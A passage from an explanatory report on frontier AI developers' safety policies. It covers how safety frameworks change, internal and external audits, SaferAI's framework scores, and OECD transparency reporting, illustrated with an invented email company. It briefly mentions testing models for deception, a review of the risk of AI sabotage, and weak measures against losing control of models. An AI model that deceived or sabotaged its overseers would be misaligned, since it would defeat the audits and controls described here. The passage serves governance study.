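Critics can reply that the new conditions are unlikely to be met when they matter most. Anthropic judges both its own lead and the size of the risk. In a close race, every developer could honestly believe that a rival was level or ahead, so if they all adopted the same rule, none would have to delay. The promise to match competitors is similarly weak, because it requires a high standard only if some competitor sets one.

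Later events partly support both sides. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026 and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so a company can stop work without having promised to. But these pauses covered only part of its work, and nobody could have predicted them from the conditions in the policy. In August the company wrote that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. This fits its stated reason for dropping the unilateral promise, though no such arrangement yet binds its competitors.

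Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy. The roadmap is meant partly to help departments coordinate large projects. Public goals let outsiders see when the company falls behind, but they constrain it less than a condition it must meet before training a model.

OpenAI's summary of its 2025 revision may have been accurate in what it covered, but it left out the most contested change. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented a sharper focus on important risks, stronger requirements for reducing them and clearer guidance. Fortune drew attention to a change that loosened the rules. OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but the new framework allowed it to match a rival's "critical" release. Experts were divided, and some praised the company for publishing the update at all.

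### Telling adaptation from retreat

A policy that never changes will soon be wrong, and weakening a rule can be a reasonable correction. SaferAI's researchers found that some developers had weakened commitments without giving clear reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is correcting its policy or backing away from its commitments.

A public version history lets readers compare old and new wording. It should keep every earlier version with its date and list deletions as prominently as additions. The same practice is useful for incident notices. OpenAI (2026) left its first statement on the Hugging Face attack online and added dated updates above it, so readers can see what the company disclosed and when.

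Reasons for a policy change are most useful when they refer to evidence that somebody can check. SB 53 requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks but sets no standard for a good justification. A company could probably comply by writing that it had "updated its approach to reflect industry developments". A better justification would name the test result or incident behind the change and state whether the new rule permits anything the old one prohibited.

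Board approval makes particular people answerable for the decision. It is less informative if directors see only management's summary, so they should receive the old text, the new text and the chief risk officer's opinion. Companies also need to specify when approval is compulsory. In its November 2026 account of its risk management, OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a board committee, which leaves it unclear which decisions go to either body.

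Suppose the head of the email product wants to raise the limit from one disclosure a month to two. The number of users has doubled from 40,000 to 80,000, so each user's risk would stay the same. This is a reasonable argument for the change, although the number of people harmed each year would rise from 12 to 24. Now suppose the user count doubled in January, but she proposes the change only in June, a week after tests measured 1.8 disclosures a month. The growth in users no longer explains the timing. The directors may approve the higher limit anyway, in which case the change log should include the failed tests and the 12 additional people harmed each year.

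## How audits and public reports check the policy

Even if the email company's change log is complete and its directors approved every entry, customers have only the company's word that engineers test the filter each month and that the tests are any good. The directors are in much the same position without an independent check, which an audit provides. A public report gives outsiders something to compare with what the company does. The company and its figures are again invented.

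### Whether a policy is adequate, followed and effective

A policy can require the wrong things, staff can ignore it, or it can make no difference to the people it should protect. A check that finds one of these failures can easily miss the others.

In February 2027, an auditor could have confirmed that the email company tested its rule on account numbers as the policy required, and that the rule passed. But the test contained only plain text, and in March two users' bank statements reached strangers as scanned documents. Staff had followed the policy, but the policy was inadequate. To discover that, the auditor would have had to check whether the test was good enough as well as whether staff had run it.

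Measuring whether a policy reduces harm is even harder. If disclosures fall from two a month to one after the company adds a control, the control may have worked, or criminals may have moved to a rival's product. The company needs a fair comparison, such as a group of users who receive the control a few months later.

| Check | Is the policy adequate? | Do staff follow it? | Does it reduce harm? |
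|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Partly, if auditors may criticise the policy itself | Yes, with enough access | Partly; it can show that a control works |
| External compliance review | Usually not | Yes, within the agreed scope | No |
| Outside tests of a model | Partly; a bad result can expose a weak policy | Partly | Only under test conditions |
| Rating of published frameworks | Partly; it can show what is missing | No | No |
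| The company's own public report | Readers can form a view | Only on the company's word | No |
| Incident records before and after a change | Partly | No | Yes, with a fair comparison |

### What internal auditors examine

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies the professional standards for internal auditors to AI developers and sets out options and trade-offs. It doesn't measure whether audited developers have fewer accidents, so its advice rests on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

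An audit of a model might check whether a test for dangerous capabilities reflects what the model can do, or whether a filter withstands determined attackers. Such audits provide the most direct evidence about the source of the risk. They are also the most expensive, because they require scarce specialists and can delay a release, and their findings go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods.

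An audit of the systems around a model covers access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary technology auditors have many of the necessary skills, and these controls change more slowly than models. The audit can show that staff would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed.

An audit of governance examines who makes decisions, what information they receive, and whether the company keeps its published commitments. It is the cheapest of these audits and its findings last longest, but a company can pass it while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known weaknesses that it hadn't patched.

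The email company could make the same mistake. An auditor who read only the minutes would find a well-run committee discussing the claim that 98 per cent of hostile emails fail. The auditor would have to look at the tests to see why that claim is misleading.

Auditors can't examine everything, so they start from the risk register, trace how each serious risk could lead to harm, and identify the controls along that path. The head of audit then drafts a plan for auditing these controls and the board approves it. In an illustrative plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to auditing a developer's tests for dangerous hacking ability, 100 to its safety filters and 80 to its incident response.

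### A sample audit test

One test that Gomez and colleagues suggest is to look for any release that went ahead despite a documented safety concern that nobody had resolved. The main evidence is the unredacted minutes of the board and its risk committee. The email company has a rule that a written dissent from the chief risk officer suspends a launch until the board committee meets. Its auditor could test the rule like this:

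| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List every release and major change in the past year | Engineers' deployment records | 14 changes |
| Match each one to a decision | Unredacted minutes of the management risk committee | 13 matches; the product team had treated the other change as routine |
| Look for objections | The chief risk officer's written opinions and interviews with the risk team | Two written dissents, and one objection that nobody wrote down |
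| Check that each dissent suspended the launch | Board committee minutes and the times at which features went live | One feature went live two days before the directors met |

The auditor starts with the engineers' records because a launch that bypassed the committee wouldn't appear in the committee's minutes. The auditor also interviews staff because a risk analyst whose manager talked her out of an objection has left no record of it.

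Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation. The rule on dissents is well designed, but it failed once in operation. The change that the product team treated as routine points to a flaw in the design, because the policy never defined "routine". Retraining might prevent the dissent rule from failing again, but the company has to rewrite the policy to fix the design flaw.

The auditor can check all 14 changes. If engineers made 1,500 requests to open customers' logs, she would probably check a sample. Suppose she picks 25 at random. If one request in ten broke the rules, she would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If one in 50 did, her chance would be only about 40 per cent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread abuse but poor evidence against occasional abuse.

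Each finding in the audit report needs a rating, a recommendation, a response from management, an owner and a date. In a sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a developer's routine deletion leaves too little of each conversation in the incident logs for investigators to work out what happened. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. The email company's investigators had a similar problem in March. Its data protection officer should see a finding like this in draft, because an auditor who thinks only about incidents may recommend keeping letters that the company is supposed to delete under its impact assessment.

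### Who audits, and how often

An in-house audit team knows the company's systems and can work without taking sensitive material outside the company. But outsiders may suspect the team of going easy on its employer, and the company may have to recruit from its own safety teams to find people with enough technical knowledge. Someone who moves from safety to audit needs a cooling-off period before reviewing controls they helped build.

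An outside audit firm brings experience from other companies, and a developer can hire one quickly. But the developer must share its secrets more widely, and the firm may also want to sell it consultancy or software. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement for frontier developers, in which an in-house head of audit plans the audits and brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive evidence can then stay with in-house staff. The main danger is confusion over who must follow up a finding. The company can avoid this by making the head of audit responsible for following up every finding.

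In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current, but each one takes weeks of interviews and paperwork, and much of that work falls to the safety staff whose other work is most urgent. Quarterly audits make the most sense after a serious incident, when directors need to know whether a fix has lasted.

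Revising the audit plan more often is much cheaper. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An audit plan based on a ranking of the company's risks in August could have set aside too little time for attacks carried out mostly by AI. Gomez and colleagues treat an annual plan with updates during the year as the minimum for a frontier developer. For urgent problems, they suggest short reviews of six to eight weeks.

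Software can also check some controls continuously. For example, the email company's software searches its logs daily for old text, and a similar program could examine all 1,500 log requests instead of 25. Somebody then has to audit the program, which may need access to a lot of sensitive data.

### What auditors need to see

The strength of an audit depends on its evidence. An auditor can learn what the company intends from organisation charts and policies, and whether a control could work from procedures and system documents. Establishing that the control does work requires interviews, incident records, logs or direct tests. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose manufacturer had documented procedures that staff systematically failed to follow.

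Giving auditors full access to a model is risky because a thief who obtained its weights could use it without any of the developer's safeguards. A developer can reduce that risk by having auditors work in a closed computing environment with no internet connection, no way to copy files, and a record of everything they do. It can also limit how much they see and for how long. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, temporary and limited access to the normally hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

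METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models relied mostly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions. This approach protects secrets, but the reviewer has to trust the answers. Under professional standards, auditors who can't get enough evidence should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions. Directors should look for that phrase, because a clean report based on policies alone is much weaker evidence than one based on logs.

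Auditors should also see no more personal data than they need. To check that the email company deletes text after 14 days, an auditor needs the date of each entry but has no reason to read the letters.

### Audits from outside

Developers already pay for some outside checks. Specialist firms test particular models, and security certificates cover particular systems. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these checks covered a developer's governance as a whole or whether it followed its own safety framework.

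Stelling and colleagues rated twelve developers' frameworks for SaferAI. They gave the highest score for external audit, 90 per cent, to G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates that commits to an annual outside audit of its compliance. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for a review about once a year, but its 2025 policy limited the reviewers to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so they could have reported whether staff completed a risk assessment on time but not whether the assessment was correct. Internal audit was rarer, and seven of the twelve frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for it.

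Governments have begun to push for outside audits. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, and the White House accord asks its signatories to hire an external auditor. A legally required audit is better than a voluntary one because the company can't cancel it in a difficult year. How much the audits reveal will depend on how independent the auditors are and what standards they measure the company against.

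When a company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings, even if nobody asks it to. The company can reduce this pressure by letting the board committee hire the auditor for a fixed term and barring the auditor from selling the company other services. It should also let the auditor publish a summary without the company's approval. Stelling and colleagues looked for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports, and all twelve frameworks scored zero.

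The problem is worse because people who understand frontier AI often have ties to the companies that develop it. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and then rated it third of twelve. Bogen and colleagues, whose assessment of developers' public reports was published by the Brookings Institution, disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings and that one author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These disclosures show how few informed reviewers have no ties to the companies, though they don't show that either study is biased.

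The lack of standards may be the greater difficulty. An accountant checks a company's books against rules the company didn't write, but an AI auditor often has only the developer's own framework. The less the developer promises in it, the easier the audit is to pass. The xAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed said the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards", a claim so vague that an auditor could hardly fail a company on it. Amazon's framework named the encryption standards the company uses, which an auditor can check quickly.

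### SaferAI's ratings of twelve frameworks

Ratings of published frameworks address part of this problem by comparing every company with the same outside benchmark. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria, based on the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, and scored each from zero, for no mention, to 100 per cent. They gave less credit for commitments worded with "may" than for those worded with "will". One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and a second scored the fourth, governance, then two others reviewed all the results.

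| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
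| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row shows the score of an imaginary company that copied the best answer any of the twelve gave on each criterion. Its score of 54 per cent is far short of the benchmark but three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

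The gap is widest in governance, where the imaginary company scores 75 per cent and the median is 20. Banks and airlines have had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors for decades, so developers could copy these arrangements. Yet eight of the twelve frameworks scored zero for an executive risk officer, and only G42's documented a proper risk committee of managers. Companies did better at describing how they decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50 per cent.

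Even the best practices scored only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risks. The necessary methods may not exist yet, since nobody knows how to show that a given capability threshold keeps the chance of catastrophe below a stated limit. Measures against losing control of a model scored a median of 6 per cent, and the frameworks mostly described research that the companies hoped to do.

xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened some promises when they revised their frameworks during the study. xAI's February 2025 draft promised that outside testers would examine its safeguards, but its August version dropped this. Google DeepMind had named three councils that might review its decisions. Version 3.0 of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider now knows less about who decides.

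### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored companies against a deliberately high standard taken from older industries, so a score of 18 per cent doesn't mean that a company is 18 per cent safe. They also point out that low scores are natural in such a young field. Three of the six researchers helped to write the framework behind the criteria, and readers who think the framework suits aviation better than AI will find the scores less worrying.

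The paper's main caveat is that its scores are based on documents, which may not reflect practice. A company scores too low if its staff are careful but its framework is brief, and too high if it makes detailed promises and breaks them. xAI, for example, scored 75 per cent for its commitment to disclose information about risks. Yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite having promised to share evaluation results.

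The study also records whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company can score well for a capability threshold that it has set far too high. Scoring involves judgement too, but the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can dispute individual ones.

Other raters reach different results because they look at different evidence. SaferAI's study gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. The Future of Life Institute's index of December 2025 also placed Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI's score is useful for judging what Meta has promised, but the broader ratings are a better guide to its safety work as a whole.

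The study's ratings have quickly become dated. Its two highest scores went to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework, which the company began to rewrite in August 2026. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its changes at length, which neither xAI nor Google DeepMind had done.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The OECD runs the reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer 39 questions about how they identify risks, protect their systems, govern themselves and tell users about AI-generated content, among other subjects. The OECD publishes their answers in full.

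*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyses the first 20 reports, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Organisations commonly combined numerical measures with expert judgement, and those with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish details of their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed more through contracts. Most told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks.

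Several participants said writing the report had helped them more than they expected, because legal, technical and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. Writing a report would plausibly have this benefit even if no outsider read it.

The OECD (2025) said when it announced the analysis that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports are weaker evidence than that suggests, because they contain only what the companies chose to write about themselves. OECD staff check that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

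An organisation that reports can appear under the framework's brand on the OECD's website, but this does not endorse the organisation or certify its compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that supplied inaccurate information or acted contrary to its report. Since nobody routinely checks the answers, the OECD would probably learn of such a case only from a journalist, a regulator or one of the organisation's staff.

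### The Brookings assessment and version 2.0

Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Their review of the reports is stronger evidence than the survey, which is a poor guide to what the whole industry thinks because they recruited participants through mailing lists and social media, and researchers were the largest group.

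They found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Organisations described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. On privacy, companies tended to confirm they had policies without explaining, for example, how they remove personal details from training data. The answers lacked detail partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something, not how.

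The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen covered the whole organisation, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other pages, which a company can change after submitting its report. The developers under the most public scrutiny had plenty of staff to write detailed answers, but they sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to documents they had already published.

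Bogen and colleagues want each report to show which parts were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. This improvement would take little effort. Readers could then give audited paragraphs more weight than unaudited ones, and they would notice if a report had no audited paragraphs.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May. The new version is simpler to complete, has different questions for those who build models and those who use them, and covers AI agents. These changes respond to complaints, especially from small firms, but the OECD announced no new check on whether the answers are true.

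More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version at its launch, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic and Google had reported in the first round but weren't on that list, though they could still submit later. The next analysis will use reports that arrived by 1 September 2026, and the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes it as still to come. Until then, the number of pledges shows interest in the framework but not whether risk management has improved.

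### Whether disclosure rewards good writing

Outsiders can hold a company to its promises only if they have seen them. Publication also lets competitors copy good ideas, and it makes it harder for a developer to claim that a measure is impractical when a rival has committed to it. Investors and customers can ask why one developer has a risk officer and another does not.

Critics worry that companies will improve their documents rather than their safety practices. The email company could quickly raise its score in a study like SaferAI's by changing "may" to "will" throughout its framework, but that change alone would not make users safer. A company could also have a consultant write an excellent framework without ever having tested a filter.

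Enforcement can tempt developers to make vague promises, which are harder to break. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final framework of August left the thresholds out. Critics fear that developers will drop thresholds after their models exceed them. The timing fits that concern but doesn't prove that one event led to the other.

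Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as a record of companies' experiments than as a way to hold the companies to account. The flexible wording that suits such a record prevents accountability. A company could serve both purposes by separating the commitments it will keep from the parts it is still trying out, and letting auditors test the commitments.

Participants in the OECD's first round strongly objected to any ranking of their reports because they thought it would punish honesty. A ranking based on admitted failures could do so. Suppose one email company publishes a limit of one disclosure a month and admits to 14 in a year, while a rival promises only to "minimise" disclosures and publishes no figures. The ranking would put the rival first. But without any comparison, neither company gains much by being specific. Raters could avoid both problems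 by giving credit for claims that somebody can check, without deducting any for faults that the company itself reports.

The wording of a disclosure largely determines what a reader can do with it:

| What the email company publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| "We use appropriate measures to protect your messages." | Nothing |
| "We delete the text of failed tasks after 14 days." | Ask a regulator or auditor to test it |
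| "On 4 May an outside auditor searched all our logs and backups and found 212 texts older than 14 days. We have deleted them and corrected the backup schedule." | See that the promise failed, how badly, who found out and what changed |

The last statement is the most useful and the most embarrassing. It could also lead to a fine, so the company's lawyers may well advise against it. Regulators could make such statements more common by being more lenient with companies that find, correct and publish a breach than with those that conceal one.
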